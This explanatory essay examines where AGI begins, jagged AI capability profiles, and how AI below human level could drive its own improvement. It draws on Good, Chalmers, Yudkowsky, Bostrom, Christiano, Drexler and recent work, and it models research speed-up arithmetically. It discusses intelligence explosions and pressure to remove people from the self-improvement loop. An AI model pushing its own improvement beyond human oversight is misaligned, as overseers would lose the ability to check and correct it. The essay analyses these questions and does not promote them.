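# Where AGI begins: the human-level threshold, starting points below it, and what depends on the line

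## What AGI and human-level AI mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks. Most people who use the term define the threshold by comparison with human ability, and several of the largest AI companies have made reaching it their stated goal. Definitions differ on whether to compare a machine with an average adult or with leading experts, and on whether to count every task a person can do or only paid work.

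AGI is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which handles one kind of task. A chess program may beat every human player and still be useless for reading a letter. For decades, AI researchers had most of their successes with narrow systems. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists chess, healthcare diagnostics, forecasting and driving as examples. A general system would apply what it knows from one field to another and cope with problems its builders had not prepared it for. Generality is a matter of degree, since any real system will be better at some kinds of problem than others.

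### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper on how new technologies might set off arms races. He meant machines that would match or exceed the human brain in speed and complexity, could acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace a human in almost any part of industrial or military work. They did not have to be conscious or have abilities the job did not require. Gubrud focused on replacement because a state that could hand its mines, factories and battle planning to machines would no longer be limited by people, who get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars.

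Hardly anyone noticed the phrase, and a few years later a group of AI researchers arrived at it independently. One of them, Ben Goertzel, recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". A Chinese-language essay, Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), dates the start of the book project to 2001 and includes Pei Wang, Peter Voss and Eliezer Yudkowsky in the discussion of names. Goertzel recalls that the book came out in 2005, while IBM dates it to 2007. Gubrud's earlier use of the term came to light only around 2005, when he pointed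 it out in an online discussion.

The group could have used "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil was using for much the same idea, but Goertzel had two objections. The term implied that other systems were "weak AI", which he considered a needlessly insulting name for a machine like Deep Blue, which played chess very well. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "AGI" avoided both problems and echoed the "g factor", the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel was never entirely happy with "AGI" either, partly because nobody has a clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

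### Human-level AI and superintelligence

Human-level AI is AI that matches a stated group of humans on a stated set of tasks. The term means little unless both are stated. For example, a program that translates contracts better than most adults but worse than most professional translators is at human level if the comparison is with adults in general, and below it if the comparison is with professional translators. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks.

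A system's breadth and its level of ability are separate measurements, but people often confuse them. In a September 2026 interview with Musser for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas observes that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, but it is narrow. The first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) were general even though they were barely articulate. On this view, a machine can be general and still be worse than people at nearly everything it does.

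The early users of the term did not expect machines to stop at the human level, or even to spend long there. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser. In 1997, Gubrud had argued that a machine that merely reproduced human reasoning would outperform a person from the start, because it could work without breaks, use fast calculation and databases directly, and be copied without twenty years of schooling. He thought it likely that AI would develop in unexpected forms and bypass human equivalence altogether.

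The best-known definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is demanding in that the systems must work largely on their own and do better than humans, while many other definitions require them only to do as well. It is also loose, because OpenAI did not specify which humans, how large a majority "most" is, or whether to count work by hours, wages or number of occupations. The restriction to economically valuable work is part of a wider narrowing of the term. Researchers at first had in mind any task a human could do, including making coffee or fixing a car, but cut this back to tasks at a computer when robotics lagged behind, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. OpenAI now puts less weight on the idea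 of AGI. The principles that its chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 focus more on the present, according to Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

### The label and the start of self-improvement

With so much left open, people can disagree about whether the same machine is AGI. They did so in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Neither specified a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, and no test is generally accepted. Brockman's colleagues gave different answers at around the same time. Huxiu quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI was not quite there but would have an internal system worth calling AGI by the end of the year. It quotes Mark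 Chen, the chief research officer, as putting the company 80% of the way there.

Better test results would settle only part of this dispute. Agüera y Arcas holds that AGI came with the first capable language models. In 2023, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that it was already here, citing those models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, withholds the label because he thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet and should learn better than people do from far less material. Agüera y Arcas and Bach could accept every published score for Astra and still disagree, because Agüera y Arcas is judging the range of a machine's abilities and Bach is judging how efficiently it acquires them.

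The question of when a system counts as AGI is separate from the question of when AI starts to drive its own improvement. AI companies already use AI to write code, run experiments and analyse results, and the systems they build this way can contribute more to the next round. This is recursive self-improvement, whether or not people are involved in the cycle. Finding out how far it has gone requires measuring how much of the research AI does and how much faster the research moves as a result, but it doesn't require deciding whether the system is AGI.

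People often assume that the two points coincide, or that the second follows directly from the first. Gubrud wrote of AI systems taking part in their own improvement "once they reach human-equivalent levels" of knowledge and reasoning. AGI is seen as a turning point largely because of this assumption. A machine that can do everything people can do can also do AI research, and so can build something better than itself.

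But AI research is one occupation among thousands, and a machine can be useful in it without mastering the rest. A system that programs well and runs experiments cheaply could speed up work on its successors even if it were very bad at teaching a class or negotiating a lease. It would fall well short of OpenAI's definition but still matter a great deal for later AI development. A "seed AI", designed to improve itself from a weak start, is the extreme version of this idea. In its own reporting, OpenAI distinguishes being useful in AI research from meeting its definition of AGI. Its *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) describes an automated "research intern" that helps to build new models while people still set the priorities and judge the results.

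AGI could also come before AI that speeds up AI research. If Agüera y Arcas is right, AGI arrived with language models that were little help in designing better ones. A future system might likewise do most paid work but still depend on a few human researchers to choose which ideas to pursue. A forecast of when AGI will arrive therefore can't be assumed to predict when AI will start to speed up its own progress.

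### The jagged profile

The two points can differ because an AI system's abilities do not all improve at the same rate. A system may be far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others, a pattern researchers call jagged. According to Huxiu's summary of a framework that Legg and other DeepMind researchers published in March 2026, leading models are ahead of most people in mathematics, factual memory and pattern recognition. They are behind ordinary people at learning from new experience, keeping track of context in a long conversation and reading social situations.

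AI models fail some elementary tasks. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Models from several companies got these wrong. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated runs and closely related versions of a question. The drop shows that a model can have an ability and fail to use it reliably. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception. These figures overstate how often an ordinary user would see such failures, because each original question was included only if at least one of five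 test models got it wrong.

AI abilities are also uneven within single occupations, including AI research, the one that matters most for self-improvement. On November 18, OpenAI published a second report titled *Research acceleration* (2026), with figures for its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks lasting several hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed three times out of four on complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

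How a machine learns partly explains why its mistakes can differ from a person's. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) demonstrates this with a small language model trained on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. Bhatia wrote each solved puzzle as a string of symbols, with the starting board followed by the moves, and trained the model to predict the next symbol. Such a model is given examples to imitate but not the rules, so there is no particular reason to expect its mistakes where a person would find the puzzle hard.

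OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of an ordinary computer. The gap between these scores does not establish that Astra's abilities are jagged, because the two percentages have no common scale, and without human scores on both tests we cannot tell which result is further from human level. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, considered the number of results instead. Writing in August, days after OpenAI had announced solutions to ten major problems, he argued that language models work much faster than people, so if they were better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics, they should have produced far more results. Gowers expected this assessment to date quickly, and the proofs of the following months have weakened the inference.

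"Human-level" is an awkward description of any whole AI system because AI's abilities are uneven compared with people's. As AI improves, it surpasses people at some tasks earlier than others, so by the time it matches them at the last task, it will long have been superhuman at the first.

The strongest AI systems of late 2026 do best on tasks where a computer can check the answer. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Leading models can also finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, according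 to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the latest measurements by the nonprofit evaluator METR. The models do worse when the work calls for judgment and has no checkable answer. The research group Epoch AI tried six of them on real tasks from its own office, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, to be a substantial step up on checkable tasks. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

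## How an AI below human level could help improve itself

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, makes the best-known argument that machines could take over their own improvement. It starts with an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defined as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and argued that people would not need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine.

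I. J. Good's machine has to surpass people at everything, but his argument depends only on its ability to design machines.

### From human level upward

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke the argument into steps. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

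1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

"Soon" means within decades, and each premise allows for disasters or a decision to stop.

Chalmers supports the second premise by looking at how people might build the first AI. If a machine learning algorithm produced a human-level system, its developers could probably improve the algorithm or extend the training to get a better one. Having children also produces human-level intelligence, but having more of them does not produce steadily cleverer ones.

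The third premise is Good's argument. It depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his example of how this could fail, a 10% gain in one generation leads to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. The gains never stop, but together they come to only about 21%. The thesis could also fail if more intelligent systems were not much better at design.

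Reaching human level would therefore not guarantee an intelligence explosion. J. S. Hall points out that if people can build a machine that is their equal, that machine can presumably build its own equal too, but that doesn't mean either can keep improving without limit.

Chalmers conceded that the path to AI++ "need not start at the human level". A system far less intelligent than people would be enough if it could produce a significantly better system, which could do the same in turn. He was not sure such a system would exist. His nearest examples were the Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a self-improving program that nobody had implemented, and evolution, which produced intelligent creatures from less intelligent ones.

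Chalmers also restates the argument without mentioning general intelligence. This version requires only one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and another ability people care about that rises along with it. It suits AI systems with uneven abilities much better, because a system's weakness at other things matters only if it holds back the self-improving ability.

In both versions, though, the system does the designing, so neither covers an AI that is too weak to design its successor but can still help the people who do.

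### Seed AI and its programmers

Eliezer Yudkowsky had described such a partnership eight years earlier. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) introduced the idea of a seed AI, which would improve by understanding and modifying itself. Programmers would first have to build a working general mind, however feeble, because an AI needs some intelligence before it can improve itself.

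A young seed AI would understand only small parts of itself. Its programmers would give it one of those parts to improve, with a simple measure of success. Once the AI had improved the part, it would be partly responsible for how that part worked. If the programmers later made the whole AI more intelligent, it could improve the part again, so one human improvement would lead to a second by the AI. While the AI influenced only a few parts, these extra gains would be small and might not lead to a third round. They would grow as the AI took over more of its own design.

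Yudkowsky contrasts a seed AI with human culture. In human culture, knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, but the brains that do the work have stayed roughly the same for thousands of years. With a seed AI, the system doing the work also improves. But it starts out very weak, so we can't infer from human progress that its early growth would be even exponential. He expected human programmers to dominate the early period entirely.

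He divides the shift from human-driven to AI-driven improvement into four epochs:

1. The AI can do no more than an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster without changing what they do. It is no more help to a programmer than an ordinary compiler.
2. The AI understands a handful of its own components and can improve them. Its work is a sign of progress but does not significantly speed up development. Very occasionally, a major improvement by the programmers leads to another by the AI.
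3. The AI makes significant improvements and may have taken over a good part of the work. Overall progress still comes almost entirely from the programmers' creativity.
4. The AI and the programmers make roughly the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it. Alternatively, they get more done because there are many of them or the AI is slow.

Yudkowsky stops the list there because AI researchers at the time considered it taboo to discuss what came next. He says the obvious continuation is an epoch in which the AI contributes as much as the programmers, then one in which it contributes more. He also describes a point of open-ended self-improvement, after which progress could continue without programmers.

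OpenAI's automated "research intern", which works under human direction, is closest to the third epoch. An AI could do most of the tasks in a laboratory and still belong to that epoch if people supplied nearly all the important ideas. So the share of tasks that AI completes, though fairly easy to measure, is not enough to tell the third epoch from the fourth.

Yudkowsky uses a separate scale for general intelligence. Tool-level AI, at the bottom, does what its programmers directly specify or learns within a single domain. A prehuman AI has some recognisable parts of a mind but not a significant subset of human intelligence. He says a toaster oven is not a "prehuman chef", but a general kitchen robot might be. An infrahuman AI has the same basic kind of intelligence as a person and may excel in a few domains, but it is substantially inferior overall. As a test, he suggests asking whether people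 who talk to it recognise a mind on the other end.

Keeping the two scales separate allows an AI to be infrahuman in general and still reach a late epoch of self-improvement.

### Why the AI need not wait

According to Yudkowsky, an AI "does not need to wait for full human-equivalence" before it can improve on its programmers' work. The optimizing compiler already shows how. A skilled programmer may still beat it on a short stretch of critical code, but nobody wants to tune an entire program by hand. The compiler is fast and doesn't get bored, so it can do far more of this work than a person would. A more advanced AI could bring the same persistence to higher levels of design. Good had also noticed that people and machines have complementary strengths, and thought machines were better at fast, accurate routine calculation and people at imagination.

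Yudkowsky's other reason is that people are not very good at programming. He likens a programmer to a blind painter, because evolution gave us a visual system but nothing comparable for code. If developers gave an AI a built-in sense for code, it might program better than people while remaining behind them in general intelligence.

Language models learned to program largely from examples of code, so developers did not need to design such a sense. Still, much as Yudkowsky expected, the models' programming is well ahead of many of their ordinary abilities. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the AI industry, even calls today's coding assistants superhuman, but it argues that self-improvement, though real, will not lead to a fast takeoff, meaning a very rapid rise to superintelligence.

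The comparison with a compiler has a weakness. People can leave a compiler to work alone because it is supposed to preserve what a program does, but an AI that redesigns a training method offers no such assurance. If it proposes a thousand changes and most are poor, someone has to find the good ones, which may take longer than doing the work by hand. The AI's persistence therefore makes up for its lack of ability only where its changes are quick to check.

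### Whether AI can stay at the human level

Yudkowsky also argues that AI will not stay at the human level for long. He thinks AI could plausibly remain below human level or far above it, but not at it. Better software, faster chips and more hardware can all improve an AI, and he considers it too much of a coincidence for all of them to fail at the human level. Humans are merely the first species intelligent enough to build computers, and there is no evidence that evolution had reached a limit. An AI's strengths also differ so much from a person's that there is no reason to expect it to have a human balance of abilities.

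The point about balance has held up well. Today's leading models are much better at some tasks than others. Nobody has built a system with a human balance of abilities, and no major developer seems to be heading towards one.

But a jagged profile makes it harder to say that AI passes through the human range quickly. Chess programs overtook the best players decades ago, while some models of 2026 still miscount steaming coffee mugs. An AI may go from poor to superhuman on one task in a few years and remain below people on another for much longer. AI could therefore spend a long period neither clearly below human level nor clearly above it. Yudkowsky would be right that no system is human-equivalent during this period, but people would have good reason to work with AI throughout it, since each could do things the other could not.

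AI progress might also slow near the human level because today's models learn mostly from what people have written. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) discusses the hypothesis that such models face an "abstraction barrier" and can recombine human concepts but not form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a modern model would reason its way to general relativity if all its scientific training text came from before Newton. AI has helped to construct new mathematics, including a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes problem in fluid flow, but such results do not rule out the barrier, because a proof might need only existing concepts. Even if the barrier is real, Genewein and colleagues add, huge numbers of fast copies could together go far beyond the human level.

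### Recalcitrance and crossover

Yudkowsky's epochs compare what people contribute with what the AI contributes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom put this comparison into a simple model in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, whether it comes from the developers, the outside world or the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If recalcitrance doubles, developers need twice the effort to improve the system at the same pace.

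*Superintelligence 6*, an online reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, observes that the equation is true by definition. It can't be used to make predictions until someone estimates the two quantities, which is difficult. In one of the better-known estimates, economists cited by Genewein and colleagues calculated that sustaining the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. In Bostrom's terms, the recalcitrance of chip improvement has increased greatly.

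Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point beyond which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions. Suppose people supply 90 units of effort and the AI supplies 10. If the AI doubles its contribution, the total rises from 100 to 110. If the AI supplies 90 units and people 10, the same doubling raises the total to 190. Before crossover the feedback is weak because most of the effort comes from people, who are not improving nearly as fast.

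*Superintelligence 6* uses Google as an example of weak self-improvement. Suppose the company makes finding things online 10% faster, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working time on searches. They would save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement would arrive only 1.0005 times as fast. If Google's products organised nearly everything its employees did, a 10% improvement in all of them might make the employees almost 10% more productive.

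In Bostrom's illustration, AI reaches the human level before crossover, but the definition of crossover doesn't require that order. In a laboratory with a thousand researchers, a single AI as good as a human researcher would supply only about a thousandth of the effort, but a hundred thousand copies of a weaker system might supply most of it if their work could be combined. Where crossover falls therefore depends on the number, speed and cost of AI systems as well as their ability.

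### Whether the easy gains are already gone

Bostrom thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, might be low around the human level. A machine that could read as well as a person could quickly learn from the text on the internet, and its owners could make it more powerful by buying more hardware.

A commenter on the reading-group guide asked why these gains would still be available, since developers would presumably have used every easy source of improvement to reach the human level. An AI that could read very fast would have read most of the internet while it was still stupid, and if hardware was cheap and helpful, its developers would already have bought a lot of it.

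Developers used online text and computing hardware to improve AI without waiting for human-level AI. Language models learned from vast amounts of online text when they could still barely write coherently. According to Genewein and colleagues, models now grow faster than the supply of useful new text, and investment in computing hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year for a decade.

One possible reply is that an AI might suddenly become able to use resources that were of little value to it before. Another commenter pointed out that someone would then have to explain the sudden change. A human-level AI might also earn money to buy more hardware, but that would matter more to a very small team than to a company already spending billions.

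The objection weakens the case for a jump at the human level, but it doesn't imply that self-improvement will be slow. If developers take the easy gains early, more of the important progress happens below that level. New gains may also become available as AI improves. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* describes a series of overlapping S-shaped curves, one for each category of work that helps to build the next AI. In each category, AI contributes little at first, then a great deal, until the remaining improvements become hard to find. Weak systems can help with the early categories, but later ones require more intelligence. Whether progress accelerates depends partly on whether AI can start contributing to the next category before the improvements in the previous one run out.

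### Mediocre self-improvers

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. Developers try to make every system as useful as they can, so they will build a poor version of a valuable ability as soon as it is worth having. Weaker self-improvers will therefore have already sped up research and changed the world by the time an excellent one arrives. Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

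The obvious counterexample is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains are fairly similar, but only humans build power stations. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build power stations, or for usefulness in general, whereas AI developers aim for it directly.

Yudkowsky rejected this argument in a 2021 discussion with Christiano. He accepted that a mediocre self-improver would come before a great one, but thought the gap might be only a month, or even an hour. He also denied that small improvements in a system must have small effects. In a nuclear pile, the reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 neutrons in the next generation, but grows if the average is 1.001. A small technical advance might likewise take AI research from needing constant human effort to sustaining itself.

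So far, events have followed the order Christiano expected. OpenAI described its research intern in early September 2026, and in November its agents still failed at more than half of research tasks lasting several hours. The mediocre period has lasted longer than the month in Yudkowsky's illustration. It could still end abruptly, because steady progress so far doesn't rule out a threshold that AI has not yet reached.

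### Research without a self-improving agent

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about timing, but both discuss an AI that improves itself. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, doubted that such an agent was needed. In a 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described recursive improvement in the technology as a whole, in which developers use each advance in algorithms or learning techniques to build a broader range of AI services. Some of those services help develop new ones, and the cycle speeds up as services take over more of the work.

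One service could generate training examples, another could search for better model designs, and a third could test the results. None of them would have to understand the whole project, modify itself or have the goal of becoming more intelligent. Laboratory staff could connect them, and later another service might do that too. On this account, it makes little sense to ask whether "the AI" has reached the human level before improvement starts, because the improvement comes from a collection of tools.

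Drexler's picture fits very well with how developers use existing language models to produce training data for new ones, since no model has to rewrite itself for this to work. It fits less well with how developers now often give the same broadly capable model many different research tasks instead of building a narrow service for each. The research may be divided into services, but one general system can do the work for all of them.

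### Three routes of improvement

Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, describe three ways AI can improve AI, each with a parallel in human history.

The first route is through code and designs, which they compare to genes. AI can help produce better training algorithms, model architectures and computer chips. Automated searches for model designs already do this, as does AlphaEvolve, in which language models guide a search for better programs. AI systems and their developers can change code in minutes, whereas people have never been able to revise their own genes quickly. This route could therefore matter much more for AI than it has for human intelligence since our species appeared.

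Data provides a second route, similar to culture. Once an AI has produced a proof, a software tool or a good solution to a problem, other systems can use it without repeating the effort, and developers can train the next model on it. The game-playing system AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by training on the results of its own play, while its underlying design stayed fixed.

AI systems can also improve through cooperation. If agents specialise and become more efficient, they free up resources for more agents, which can specialise further. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt to survive. This route is the most uncertain for AI, because today's groups of agents seem to gain more from working in parallel than from specialising.

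None of these routes requires a system to reach human level first. Genewein and colleagues write mainly about what might follow AGI, but they describe weak forms of recursive improvement, with people still involved, as "arguably already at play". They are more cautious about self-improvement through data, saying only that it may have begun.

### The evaluation problem

A cycle of improvement requires some way to tell whether the new system is better than the old one. AlphaZero could learn from wins and losses, but general intelligence has no similar score. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. If AI produces changes faster than anyone can reliably judge them, improvement may stall or the systems may get worse. Models trained repeatedly on their own output provide some evidence of this. Without careful selection of that output, they can stop improving and even degenerate.

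Yudkowsky's young seed AI avoided the problem because its programmers gave it small tasks with clear measures of success. People can play a similar role today, and experts can often recognise the mistakes of an AI that is weaker than they are. But expert judgment is slow and becomes less reliable as the AI's work approaches or exceeds the experts' own. Developers can use AI to create tests and help human judges, although Genewein and colleagues consider evaluating general ability and safety an unsolved problem.

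AI can first take over the parts of the cycle that have quick, dependable tests, such as making a program run faster. People still make the decisions where a mistake may not be apparent for months, such as which problem is worth a large experiment. Even if AI made those decisions well, some delays would remain, because experiments take time and factories have to make the chips.

### Keeping people in the cycle on purpose

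In the accounts so far, people take part because the AI is not yet good enough to improve itself without them. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), then at Meta, argue that people should stay involved by design. They want developers to aim for AI that works well with human scientists, instead of AI that replaces them as soon as possible, an approach they call co-improvement.

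Weston and Foerster propose that people and AI work together throughout the research process, choosing problems, creating tests, proposing methods, designing experiments and analysing errors. They note that coding assistants improved greatly once developers concentrated on coding, and they expect the same of research collaboration. Developers would need new benchmarks for this collaboration, and training data and methods that raise the scores. The aim is better research, which they distinguish from automating the production of as many papers as possible.

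Weston and Foerster favor co-improvement for two main reasons. It should be faster, because people and AI are currently good at different things and AI cannot yet do the whole process alone. It should also be safer, because people would have more chances to notice a badly chosen goal and correct it. Weston and Foerster do not reject superintelligence, and they expect successful co-improvement to end in a system that could improve itself. They hope that people will have guided each step and become more capable along the way.

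The claim about speed is plausible for the third of Yudkowsky's epochs, in which progress depends on the programmers' creativity. It becomes doubtful after the fourth. Once AI is better than people at making the same kinds of improvement, waiting for human approval may only cause delay. Weston and Foerster's position paper includes no experiment comparing the two approaches, so it cannot show when that change would occur. The safety argument does not depend on people being faster, but it does require them to understand the research well enough to intervene. A researcher who approves hundreds of changes a day without understanding them provides little protection.

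Weston and Foerster acknowledge that leading laboratories are "clearly aiming to develop self-improving AI" despite knowing the risks. Genewein and colleagues give an economic reason for this. As AI makes other work cheap and fast, the tasks that still need people become bottlenecks, and the pressure to automate them increases. They also warn that competition between companies and countries could override attempts to slow down, particularly without global coordination. A company can keep human researchers for purely commercial reasons as long as their contributions outweigh the delays they cause. Once they no longer do, keeping them would mean accepting slower progress for the sake of safety, with no assurance that competitors would do the same.

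## How much partial automation speeds up AI research

How long it is worth keeping people in the cycle depends on how much of the work AI can do and how much faster it does that part. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate, first for a single task, then for a whole project, and then for a series of projects in which each improves the AI used in the next. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any particular laboratory.

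### A single delegated task

Suppose a task would take a researcher T hours. The researcher can hand it to an AI that succeeds with probability p, but must spend h hours explaining the task and checking the result. If the AI fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. The expected human time is then

h + (1 − p)T

Delegation saves time when this comes to less than T, which means when h is less than pT.

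Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and delegating it to an AI takes half an hour of briefing and checking. If the AI fails, the researcher does the task themselves. At a 23% success rate, the researcher spends 2.81 hours on average, saving about 11 minutes. At 46%, the rate OpenAI reported in November for research tasks lasting several hours, the average falls to 2.12 hours, saving about 53 minutes. Doubling the success rate more than quadruples the saving because the researcher spends the half-hour either way. The break-even point is one success in six, so delegating can save time even if the AI fails most of the time.

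This depends heavily on how much of the researcher's time checking takes. If briefing and checking took an hour and a half, delegation would waste time even at a 46% success rate. If a computer could do the checking, the researcher could let the AI try repeatedly. Three independent attempts, each with a 23% chance of success, would produce at least one success 54% of the time and cut the expected human time to 1.87 hours, less than with a single attempt at 46%. The gain would be smaller in practice because attempts by the same model often fail for the same reason.

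The formula also assumes that the researcher notices every failure. An unnoticed mistake that spoils a month of experiments wastes far more than three hours.

### A whole project

Now suppose that AI speeds up a share f of a project, measured by the time that part used to take. That part runs s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before. The whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

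| Share of the work sped up | That part runs 10 times as fast | That part takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

An AI that did half the work instantly would only double the pace of research, because the other half would take as long as before. Cutting a three-hour task to 2.12 hours makes it about 1.4 times as fast, and if half of a project consisted of such tasks, the whole project would speed up by only 17%.

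The last few tasks matter most once AI is very fast. If automated tasks take no time, raising the share of work automated from 90% to 99% increases the speed-up from 10 times to 100 times. At full automation, the formula's only limit is the speed of the AI itself, and there could be a great deal of AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. In one set of tests, models used about half a million tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the paper allows for ten times more or fewer. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert researcher would cost no more to run than today's models, which may be optimistic.

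The project formula is too pessimistic in one respect because it treats the mix of work people do as fixed. If writing code takes almost no effort, a laboratory can write more of it, test more ideas and rely less on a senior researcher's guess about which idea is best.

### When progress feeds on itself

So far AI has provided a one-time speed-up. But AI research also produces better AI, which can speed up the next round. Most models of this feedback adapt a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the quality of AI software, for example how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let E be the total research effort. Then

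growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much progress increases when more researchers work at the same time, and β (beta) determines how quickly improvements get harder to find. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls these the stepping-on-toes effect and the fishing-out effect. The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. If r is 1.5, research effort that grows steadily by 10% a year supports growth in software quality of 15% a year.

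The simplest way to include partial automation is a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining inputs:

E = (human effort)^(1 − f) × (AI effort)^f

Here f is the weight of the automated work, and a 1% increase in AI effort raises total effort by about f percent. Suppose the laboratory hires nobody and buys no more chips. Human effort then stays fixed, but AI effort rises in proportion to A, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI workers. Total effort therefore grows as A^f, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(fλ − β). The growth rate increases as the software improves if fλ is greater than β, which is the same as

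f × r > 1

With r = 1.5, progress accelerates once AI does more than two thirds of the work. For example, suppose λ is 1.5 and β is 1. If AI does half the work, each doubling of software quality lowers the growth rate by 16%. If AI does two thirds, the growth rate stays the same, and if it does 90%, each doubling raises the growth rate by 27%.

If r is exactly 1, even full automation only keeps progress steady, and if r is below 1, progress slows however much of the research AI does. In either case, Good's ultraintelligent machine would not produce an intelligence explosion. If r is well above 1, acceleration can begin while people still do an important part of the research and the AI falls short of most definitions of AGI. The start of acceleration need not coincide with Bostrom's crossover either, because AI would supply most of the effort at f = 0.5, which is enough only if r is above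 2.

The condition f × r > 1 applies to a laboratory with fixed staff and computing power. AI companies have been adding both very quickly, so their progress could speed up for a time even if they don't meet the condition.

### When tasks cannot replace each other

If AI makes half the work a thousand times faster, the project formula gives an overall speed-up of just under 2, while the Cobb–Douglas formula gives about 32. The results differ because Cobb–Douglas allows a large amount of one kind of work to make up for a shortage of another. For example, a laboratory might compensate for poor judgment about which experiment to run by running hundreds of them. The project formula doesn't allow this substitution, so extra programming can't make up for a missing decision. Real research presumably lies somewhere between the two.

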